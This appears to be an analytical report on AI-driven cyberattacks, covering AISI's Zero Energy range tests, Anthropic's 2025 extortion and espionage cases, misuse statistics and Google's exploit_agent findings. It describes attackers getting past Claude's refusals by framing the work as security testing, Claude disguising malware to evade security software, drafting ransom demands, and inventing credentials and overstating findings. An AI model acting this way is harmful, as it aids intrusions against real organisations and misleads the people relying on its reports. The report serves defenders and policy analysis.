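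According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate offices, network management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what, and a forest is its outermost boundary. Someone who gains full control of the corporate forest does not automatically have any authority in the research forest.

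Staff log in through a single central service. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary office computers. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to read it or alter it unnoticed. The network also runs endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on a machine and tries to block it.

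AISI planted a route to the goal in The Last Ones but not in this test. According to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective. That makes it less likely that the test was easy by accident. But a design review can't catch mistakes that are not in the plans, and the finished network contained such mistakes.

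Each agent started on a machine with security-testing software and a connection to the network, but no login credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password itself. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this objective and switched off their internet access.

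### Results

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would widen the interval for the model's success rate to 65–99%, which is still high.

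Sol had the best result on AISI's single tasks in July and came close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Yet it never solved Zero Energy, while Astra, released about two months later, solved it in every run that it finished. Under the product rule, a moderate improvement at each step could produce such an abrupt change. Sol may also have lacked one ability that every route required.

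AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before the model's release in mid-November. Its median run took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much. It used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allows per attempt at The Last Ones. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Every run succeeded, so these are also the costs of a completed attack. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay a human tester for less than two hours.

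AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It had spent five months building the range, longer than the time between the releases of Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because both Astra models have perfect scores, the test can rank them only by speed and cost. It can't show how much harder a network would have to be before either of them failed.

### What AISI found new in the models' behaviour

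AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes the models as doing something close to research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and combined what they had learned on different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired ones that didn't work. This took knowledge of cryptography, operating system internals, and network protocols. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

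Those ranges may not have required original research. A model can finish The Last Ones by finding and using weaknesses its designers put there, so even a model capable of original research would have had little reason to do it. Some of what looks new may therefore come from the test. However, Sol was tested on the same network and did not succeed.

The contrast with older agents is still large. Some agents in the Canadian tests got stuck repeating a failed approach. An agent that did this often could not have solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. A range without a planned route has no fixed number of steps, but suppose an attack needed 30. If no mistake could be corrected, even a true success rate of 76%, the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval, would require 99.1% reliability at every step. It is much more likely that the models often failed and recovered, as one would expect of agents that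 work by experiment.

As of September, Irregular had not seen GPT-6 Astra succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can describe a single product or a whole network. To break into a single product, such as a phone, an attacker has to defeat that product's own protections. Zero Energy is a network of many products with strict settings, where an attacker can also use what one system reveals about another. Zero Energy also lacked some of the usual protections.

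### How much the test conditions matter

AISI ran the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, as it does with developers' safeguards in its other cyber tests. These safeguards limit who could carry out such an attack today, but they don't make the models less capable.

The starting position is a more serious problem. AISI had intended the agents to break into outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside, though the agents still had no credentials. So Zero Energy doesn't show that either model can get into a hardened network from outside.

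The error doesn't explain the whole result. If Sol's runs had the same faulty router, which seems likely, better access was not enough to solve the range. Starting with better access is also realistic for criminals who get their access from others. Real networks also contain errors that their owners haven't noticed. AISI missed this one in its own checks, on a network that specialists had just built to be hard to attack.

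AISI also had to turn off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that uses the computer's hardware to isolate a small part of memory from the rest of the machine. One component, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets there, so that an attacker who controls the machine still can't easily copy them. The feature didn't work well on the range because the simulated computers were running inside other simulated computers. Turning it off may have affected the results considerably, since attackers commonly move through Windows networks with stolen credentials. The feature could have slowed or blocked some routes, and without a run with it switched on, it is unclear whether the models would have found others.

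The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so the network was at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A well-run company would have installed many of those updates, but the architects' firm had left a known flaw unfixed for a month, and many real firms take longer.

It is hard to say whether a real network would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security, and the test did not measure how the models would handle those. But at a real company, attackers can also trick employees into giving away passwords or exploit forgotten old systems that often can't be updated, and Zero Energy has neither real users nor such systems.

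The goal was also limited to gaining administrative control of the research domain. That control would let an intruder read or lock most of what the company wanted to protect, so the models had done the hardest technical part of many attacks. They did not have to identify valuable research, copy it out of the network or make money from it.

### AISI's view that the results are a lower bound

AISI regards the results as a lower bound and, because of the novel behaviour, believes the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

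This is reasonable as a statement about the models on this network. They had perfect scores, so more help could only have made their attacks faster or cheaper, but on a harder network it might determine whether the attacks succeed. The results are still not a lower bound on how the models would do against real companies, because a better scaffold would not necessarily overcome a working Credential Guard, a correctly configured router and a security team. Evidence that a model has unused abilities has to be weighed against those obstacles, and Zero Energy did not measure the unused abilities or the effect of the obstacles.

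The test fills a gap in the evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold. The evidence published in September mostly concerned zero-day exploits and gave little support for the threshold's other condition, new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets. Zero Energy comes much closer to that condition, since the models devised their own techniques without being given a route. It still falls short because the attacks started from inside the network, the goal was more specific than "steal this company's research", and the target lacked some of the protections a hardened network would normally have.

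### What a security team would change

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to incidents. The software could block actions it recognised as malicious, but nobody read its alerts. In the terms used here, the range was hardened but only slightly defended.

The models' reliance on experimenting could be a handicap on a monitored network, because defenders can detect failed attempts and the risk of detection grows over a 15-hour run. There is also little evidence that the models are good at evading detection, since GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks.

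A responding defender would also change the network during the attack. If the security team resets a password, the one in the agent's notes stops working. If the team disconnects a machine, the agent may lose its tools and its access to the network. In AISI's test, the models could still rely in the twelfth hour on what they had learned in the second.

Speed helps an attacker finish before defenders respond. If a company checks its alerts only during office hours and an attack begins inside its network at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning. A median run of GPT-6 Astra would finish by early Sunday afternoon, still before staff returned on Monday. Mandiant's median time to discovery, 14 days, is more than 20 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, though defenders might notice a noisy agent sooner.

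AISI similarly says that to repeat a test result in a real attack, an attacker would have to gain initial access and then "avoid or outpace" (quoted by Mathur) whoever was monitoring the network. An agent that is bad at evading detection could still outpace slow defenders. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says that attacks by such models would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

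### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

Haigh set out the NCSC's position in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post published on the same day as AISI's results. He warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

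He also warned against dismissing it. Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This judgement comes from people who see many real networks, but the NCSC has not published an estimate of that share. Both warnings can be right, because a model that fails against a well-run bank could still succeed against thousands of firms like the architects'.

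Safeguards may not remain a barrier for long. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so they would arrive between January and March 2027. But The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind on cyber ranges, which would mean April. An open model could also succeed for the first time well before open models succeed reliably, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones.

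The NCSC tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Several of its recommendations concern the stage that Zero Energy did not test. It advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, know who is responsible for those that keep it, and fix vulnerabilities in them within hours. It also advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them, and assuming until then that an attacker may already be inside.

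Fast updates can't protect against a flaw that has no fix yet, so the NCSC also asks for continuous monitoring, practised incident response, tested backups and a way to isolate compromised machines without stopping essential work. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new. He thinks the tools and standards to protect British organisations already exist, but that organisations now need to use them more urgently.

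## The 2025 reports of AI-run extortion and espionage

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations months before any model finished AISI's simulated corporate attack. Anthropic described two such operations in 2025, one by a criminal and one by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a Claude model write and run software on the user's computer. The model did most of the hands-on work, but people directed both operations. Security experts disagreed about how much the AI had contributed.

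### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the extortion case and labels the operation GTG-2002. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, rather than locking their files as a ransomware crew would.

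The criminal used Claude at almost every stage. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and type. During break-ins, it found important servers, collected credentials and advised the criminal on gaining privileges and moving between machines. When security software blocked a malicious program, Claude devised ways to disguise it. Claude then extracted and organised medical, financial and personal records.

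Claude also helped turn the data into money. It analysed victims' finances to suggest a ransom, listed other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. AISI's ranges don't test this kind of work. Anthropic gave no figure for how many victims paid, so it is unclear how good the advice was.

The criminal steered Claude partly through a file of standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and priorities for choosing victims. Anthropic regards the file as only a guide, because the model still decided how to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. But Anthropic's reconstruction of the file includes a seven-step procedure for each new network. In the Canadian tests by Mamun and colleagues, agents did far better when an expert gave them a plan. The criminal's file may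 therefore have supplied some of the planning that models of that period lacked.

Anthropic has described the human role in this case in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and that the intrusions had begun from already compromised remote-access connections. Both descriptions can be right if "end-to-end" means only that the model took part in every stage, which is much less than carrying out the whole intrusion alone.

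### The espionage campaign, phase by phase

Anthropic detected the second operation in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days investigating the operation's extent while banning accounts, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, calls the attackers GTG-1002. They had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies.

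Anthropic concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose how it identified the hackers. Klein gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the attackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since attackers can fake them, and outsiders can't check the rest. China's foreign ministry responded that Anthropic had no evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's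 *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Before the attacks, the group built a framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several Claude agents, recorded the results and started the next phase. It also connected the agents to existing hacking tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the group presented the work to it as legitimate security testing.

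Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Claude did almost nothing in the first phase, which was choosing a target. A person entered the target into the framework and started the run.

Claude then carried out reconnaissance against several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each. It catalogued hundreds of services and picked out valuable systems such as databases. The operators gave little guidance during this work, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude tested the systems for weaknesses only after a person had reviewed its findings.

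In the third phase, Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them. It reported the results to a person, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. After receiving approval, Claude used the exploit and began to explore the network from inside.

In the fourth phase, Claude extracted passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems to move between machines, and recorded what each one opened. A person reviewed the credentials and had to authorise access to especially sensitive systems.

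Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company it searched databases, copied data out, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. A person approved the final selection. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude had already downloaded the results before the approval, so the person may have been deciding what to keep.

The last phase was documentation, which Claude handled without any approval. Throughout the attack, it kept notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, so that a different operator could take over or resume the work after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which would mean that much of the espionage work came after Claude's part ended.

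### What the 80 to 90% figure counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in this campaign and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this estimate. Anthropic based it on the number of requests, their speed and the pattern of activity, but published no formula. In the shorter summary released with the full report, Anthropic makes the broader claim that the AI did 80–90% of the whole "campaign".

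A campaign needs much more than tactical work. People chose the targets and built the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Because a framework can be reused, the human share of the work can be very large for the first attack even if it is small for each later one. In an invented example, if a framework took 300 days of work to build and each target then needed one day of supervision, the first attack would take 301 days of human work, but 30 attacks would average only 11 days each.

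The speed of the requests shows that the attack was highly automated. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each one. Anthropic's summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected this the next day. People may still have made the decisions behind the requests, because one human instruction can start a long automatic sequence.

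Ordinary software may also have done some of the work. The framework kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next, tasks that models often did badly at the time. The Incalmo scaffold, which did similar work, greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's results on MHBench. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate what Claude did from what the framework did.

Anthropic gives times for two examples, which allow another comparison of the human and AI shares. The last column is based on the assumption that the shorter times belong together and the longer times belong together.

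| Example | Claude worked for | A person worked for | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

These shares are well below 10–20%. The larger figure may include other human work, such as starting each attack and checking false results, or may just be a rough estimate. An hour of an AI agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, since several agents can run at once.

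A person supervising an AI system can do a small share of the work and still make the decisions that determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the system attacks a well-monitored firm and takes 36 actions by itself. At four other points, it offers the person three options that look equally good. Only one works, and a wrong choice alerts the firm and ends the attack. The person's four choices make up 10% of the 40 actions.

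If the person chooses correctly 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 66% of the time. If the AI system had to guess, it would succeed about 1% of the time. The person has taken a tenth of the actions and made success more than 50 times as likely. But if the AI system could choose correctly 80% of the time alone, it would succeed in 41% of attacks, and the person would add much less while still taking a tenth of the actions.

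Anthropic did not publish how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals or what would have happened without those rejections, so it is unclear which case GTG-1002 resembles. Anthropic's summary mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, but that number doesn't show how much the operators contributed, because an operator who nearly always agrees contributes less than one who often has to correct the model.

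By the same figures, such an attack may need little human time. Thirty complete attacks with six decisions each would require 180 decisions. At 20 minutes each, that is 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This fits the claim that people did 10–20% of the work, which for a ten-person job would mean one or two people. But both estimates come from Anthropic, so neither independently supports the other.

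Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that two academics doubted the figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the case looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the degree of autonomy was probably overstated. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the attack still needed a human operator. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the attack "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". Those descriptions fit the details better than Anthropic's statement that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention".

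### Invented credentials and overstated findings

Claude frequently exaggerated its results during the campaign and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claimed findings, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the checking also slowed the campaign.

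A false success can do more harm than an ordinary failure because the attack continues on a wrong assumption. Suppose an agent invents a password for the architects' login server and reports it as real. If nobody checks, the agent may mark that stage as complete and plan the rest of the attack around access it doesn't have. One agent in the Canadian tests failed in much the same way.

Software can catch some of these errors without a person. A login attempt shows immediately whether a password works, and Claude was already testing credentials in this campaign. An exploit is also fairly easy to check, because it either gives control of the machine or doesn't. It is much harder to check automatically whether a document is secret, or whether anyone in the attackers' government would want it. Attackers will therefore probably need human review longest for judging the value of the stolen material.

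Even the easy checks can be risky on a monitored network, because each invented password an agent tries adds a failed login that defenders could notice. The attackers avoid that risk if a person spots the invented passwords beforehand.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how common the errors were, and Anthropic said only "frequently" and "occasionally." If one reported credential in 20 was false, automatic testing could probably filter out the false ones, but if half were false, the operators might have spent more time checking Claude's work than the examples suggest. Such errors may also have become less common since then, given Claude Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms in the related task of finding vulnerabilities.

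### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or fingerprints of their malicious files, which other organisations use to search for the same attackers on their own networks. Anthropic's report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report gave defenders nothing they could act on. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender criticised the report's "bold, speculative claims" and lack of verifiable evidence.

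The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points to an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity on another suspected Chinese group that appeared to use language models. Unlike Anthropic's report, Volexity's included indicators. The Stack also quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic had not even named the tools the attackers used.

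Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint that the report was useless for defence, since those organisations could search for the attackers. But it doesn't help small companies outside those agreements or let independent researchers verify how autonomous the attack was. Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. Its September report on later cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators for several operations.

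Indicators such as server addresses could have helped confirm that the attacks took place, but they would not have shown whether a person or a model chose each step. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know where the model had failed, how often people had intervened, and which tasks standard tools could have done without AI. Anthropic hasn't published the records of model failures and operator decisions that would answer most of these questions.

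Critics also said the attack involved nothing new. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, and Beaumont noted that defenders have ways to detect all of the techniques described. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the tools were ordinary, but it argues that combining them well is now enough for a serious attack, and that this makes it easier for others to do the same. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, similarly told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial but that the extent to which the AI had coordinated them was worrying. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, also saw a real gain in speed and scale for attackers.

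The use of common tools is a good reason to doubt that Claude showed exceptional skill at any single task. But it doesn't justify dismissing the case as evidence about whole attacks, because human attackers also often succeed with known methods, as in the architects example. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a framework with a similar design earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

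The low success rate is harder to interpret. If "a handful" means about five, the attackers got into roughly one target in six. Anthropic hasn't said how many targets a human team would have broken into, so there is nothing to compare this with. Many of the targets were large organisations, which probably had better security than a typical small firm, and Anthropic's bans may have stopped some attacks. Ajao counted the small number of successes among the details that made the account believable. For a spy agency, five intrusions into valuable organisations could be an excellent result for one or two operators' work. But with so low a rate, the case is not evidence of reliable attacks on well-protected networks.

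Critics also argued that Anthropic stood to gain from the story. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make its model look capable, and the report recommends using AI for cyber defence. The Stack recalls a 2024 episode in which an Anthropic executive praised a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, and a researcher then pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and its fix.

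LeCun's employer had released open models of its own, so he was not a neutral judge either. Parts of the report were embarrassing for Anthropic, which disclosed that attackers had got around its safeguards and used its product to break into government agencies, and prominently described the model's invented results. These admissions make it less likely that the company made up the attack, but they do little to support the 80–90% figure. The mistake about the request rate, which overstated the speed by a factor of several hundred or more, is a reason to be more cautious about the unpublished numbers behind that estimate.

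Several observers wondered why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state group to build its own system, because companies like Anthropic are well equipped to detect misuse. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. The group may instead have chosen Claude Code because it worked better than anything they could run privately. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

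None of the critics' arguments depended on AI being useless for hacking, and some critics said it was useful. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, argues that even defenders who find current AI hacking unimpressive would be foolish to assume it will stay that way.

### What held the attack together

In both operations, the model used most of the component skills for an intrusion against real organisations. But neither operation meets all three conditions that people may have in mind when they call an attack "unaided".

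| Condition | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| No human acts during the attack | No, the criminal directed it | No, people approved important steps |
| Nobody supplies access at the start | No, it used connections that were already compromised | Yes, in Anthropic's example of a break-in |
| The scaffold is general-purpose | Mostly, though with detailed written instructions | No, the group built one for the purpose |

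Of the two cases, GTG-1002 came closer to an end-to-end intrusion by an AI system. Claude could enter a network, move through it and collect data, but a human-built framework moved it from one phase to the next. People chose the targets, decided whether to proceed, and caught at least some of the model's false claims. The case is evidence that having these skills in 2025 was still far from being able to run a campaign alone, and that a well-organised group could make up the difference with software and a few hours of supervision.

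The approvals are an imprecise measure of what the model couldn't do. The attackers never let Claude continue without them, so we can't know how often it would have succeeded. A state group might also want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign government agency even if its AI was very capable, because a mistake could cause a diplomatic incident. Human hackers working for a government may need similar permission.

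The framework was probably the greater barrier for other attackers, since few could have built one. That barrier has since fallen. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of operating had spread to every type of attacker it had investigated, and that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Newer models may also depend less on such a framework, since several have finished AISI's ranges with a simple scaffold and nobody approving their steps.

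## Misuse observed across many attackers since 2025

The 2025 extortion and espionage cases were exceptional, so they reveal little about what most attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) is a much broader study by Anthropic researchers. It covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched the activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations.

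### What the banned accounts used Claude for

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move through a network.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
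| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The small share for lateral movement fits the laboratory results from 2025, when models could write exploits but rarely got far inside a network. However, many of the 832 attackers may never have reached a network where they could try it. The share of attackers already inside a network who used Claude to go further would be a more useful figure, but the study can't provide it.

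Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these components rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and doesn't show whether its attacks succeeded.

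The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's own technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so unskilled attackers could also get a lot of help.

Use also shifted towards later stages of an attack, though Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and found that attackers preferred the early stages throughout the year. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, and automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Developing malware and other capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The risk ratings rose much more than the mix of techniques changed, so some of the rise may come from other parts of the score, such as how much Claude contributed.

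### Which attackers the study could include

The study covers only one provider. An attacker who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network by hand or with another company's model appears in the data only as a malware developer. Attackers who ran open-weight models on their own machines don't appear at all.

The study also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it omits anyone who escaped notice by disguising an attack better than GTG-1002 did. The 832 accounts are only those banned accounts with "enough detail to conduct a thorough assessment", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Heavy users leave more detail, so the typical banned account probably did less with Claude than the median account in the study, which used it for 16 techniques.

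Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The study found about 0.5 medium- or high-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the year, and about 1.3 in the second half. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, a rough calculation suggests Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. Better detection alone probably didn't cause a change that large, but it could account for a good part of it.

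### How much of an operation AI carried out in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives a better picture of who did what. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly. The amount of human direction varied a lot:

| Case | What AI did with little or no human input | What people did |
|---|---|---|
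| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking espionage group | Rebuilt malware that security products had detected, renewed stolen access, copied files from victims' cloud storage | Made each targeting decision and directed the intrusions |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for zero-days, carried out reconnaissance, gathered public documents on a schedule | Took part in the hands-on intrusions |
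| GTG-50014, data-theft and extortion group | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran programs, extracted data | Set general goals, such as using a stolen login or finding certain data |

In one GTG-50014 attack, the group obtained login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Most of this group's intrusions began with stolen credentials, so the agents often didn't have to break in. But the agents did much more than AI did for the typical account in the study of 832 accounts, and they worked in the later stages of the attack, where use of Claude had been rare.

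A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, also ran a campaign that would once have needed a team. The hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. GTG-1002 had a lower success rate, breaking into a handful of about 30 targets, but its targets were very different, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI had improved.

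People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from an attack. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly makes an attack cheaper and easier to repeat.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. None of the cyber cases involved its Mythos or Fable models, one of which was the first to finish AISI's simulated corporate attack.

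### Google's claim of a "first"

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and its subsidiary Mandiant reported on how attackers had used AI in the third quarter. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* and several other headlines suggested that an AI system had carried out a whole attack alone.

That wording seems to come from the press. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google as writing that attackers had used language models to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Those are two stages of an intrusion. But Google also wrote that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which encouraged the broader reading.

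The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which connected several language models. When the maker of a popular web application released a fix, the system compared the old and new code to find the flaw. It then wrote an exploit and launched it at sites that might not have installed the fix. These flaws were not zero-days, since fixes already existed.

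The server also held data stolen from victims and programs for later stages, such as exploring a network and keeping access to it. The presence of these programs doesn't show whether an AI agent or a person ran them. Google inferred from the victim data that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one called the system a "pilot", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026).

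It is less clear what the system achieved. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said the attacker had automated the process "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in". NDTV notes that Google did not explicitly connect any exploit the system wrote to the stolen data, or disclose how many organisations were affected. The evidence therefore supports unattended discovery, exploit writing and launching, but not an end-to-end intrusion.

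### Public attack frameworks and stealth

Google also saw attackers use publicly available frameworks, built for security testing, that coordinate several AI agents. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers used one, CAIRN, in intrusions against targets that included American aerospace organisations. Between late August and early October, another attacker used a modified version of PentAGI against organisations across Asia. Google describes only reconnaissance and vulnerability scanning in that case, so it is not evidence of a successful intrusion. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using a third framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

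These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change their approach when something fails. Google judges that they currently "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's poor score on Irregular's evasion tasks. However, investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones, so the cases Google knows about may make AI-run attacks look noisier than they are. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

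Attackers also still get AI output that doesn't work. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. Help Net Security reports that defenders had to check each of them. A system like exploit_agent can avoid much of this problem by running its own exploits, which quickly shows which ones fail.

### The PaperCut attacks

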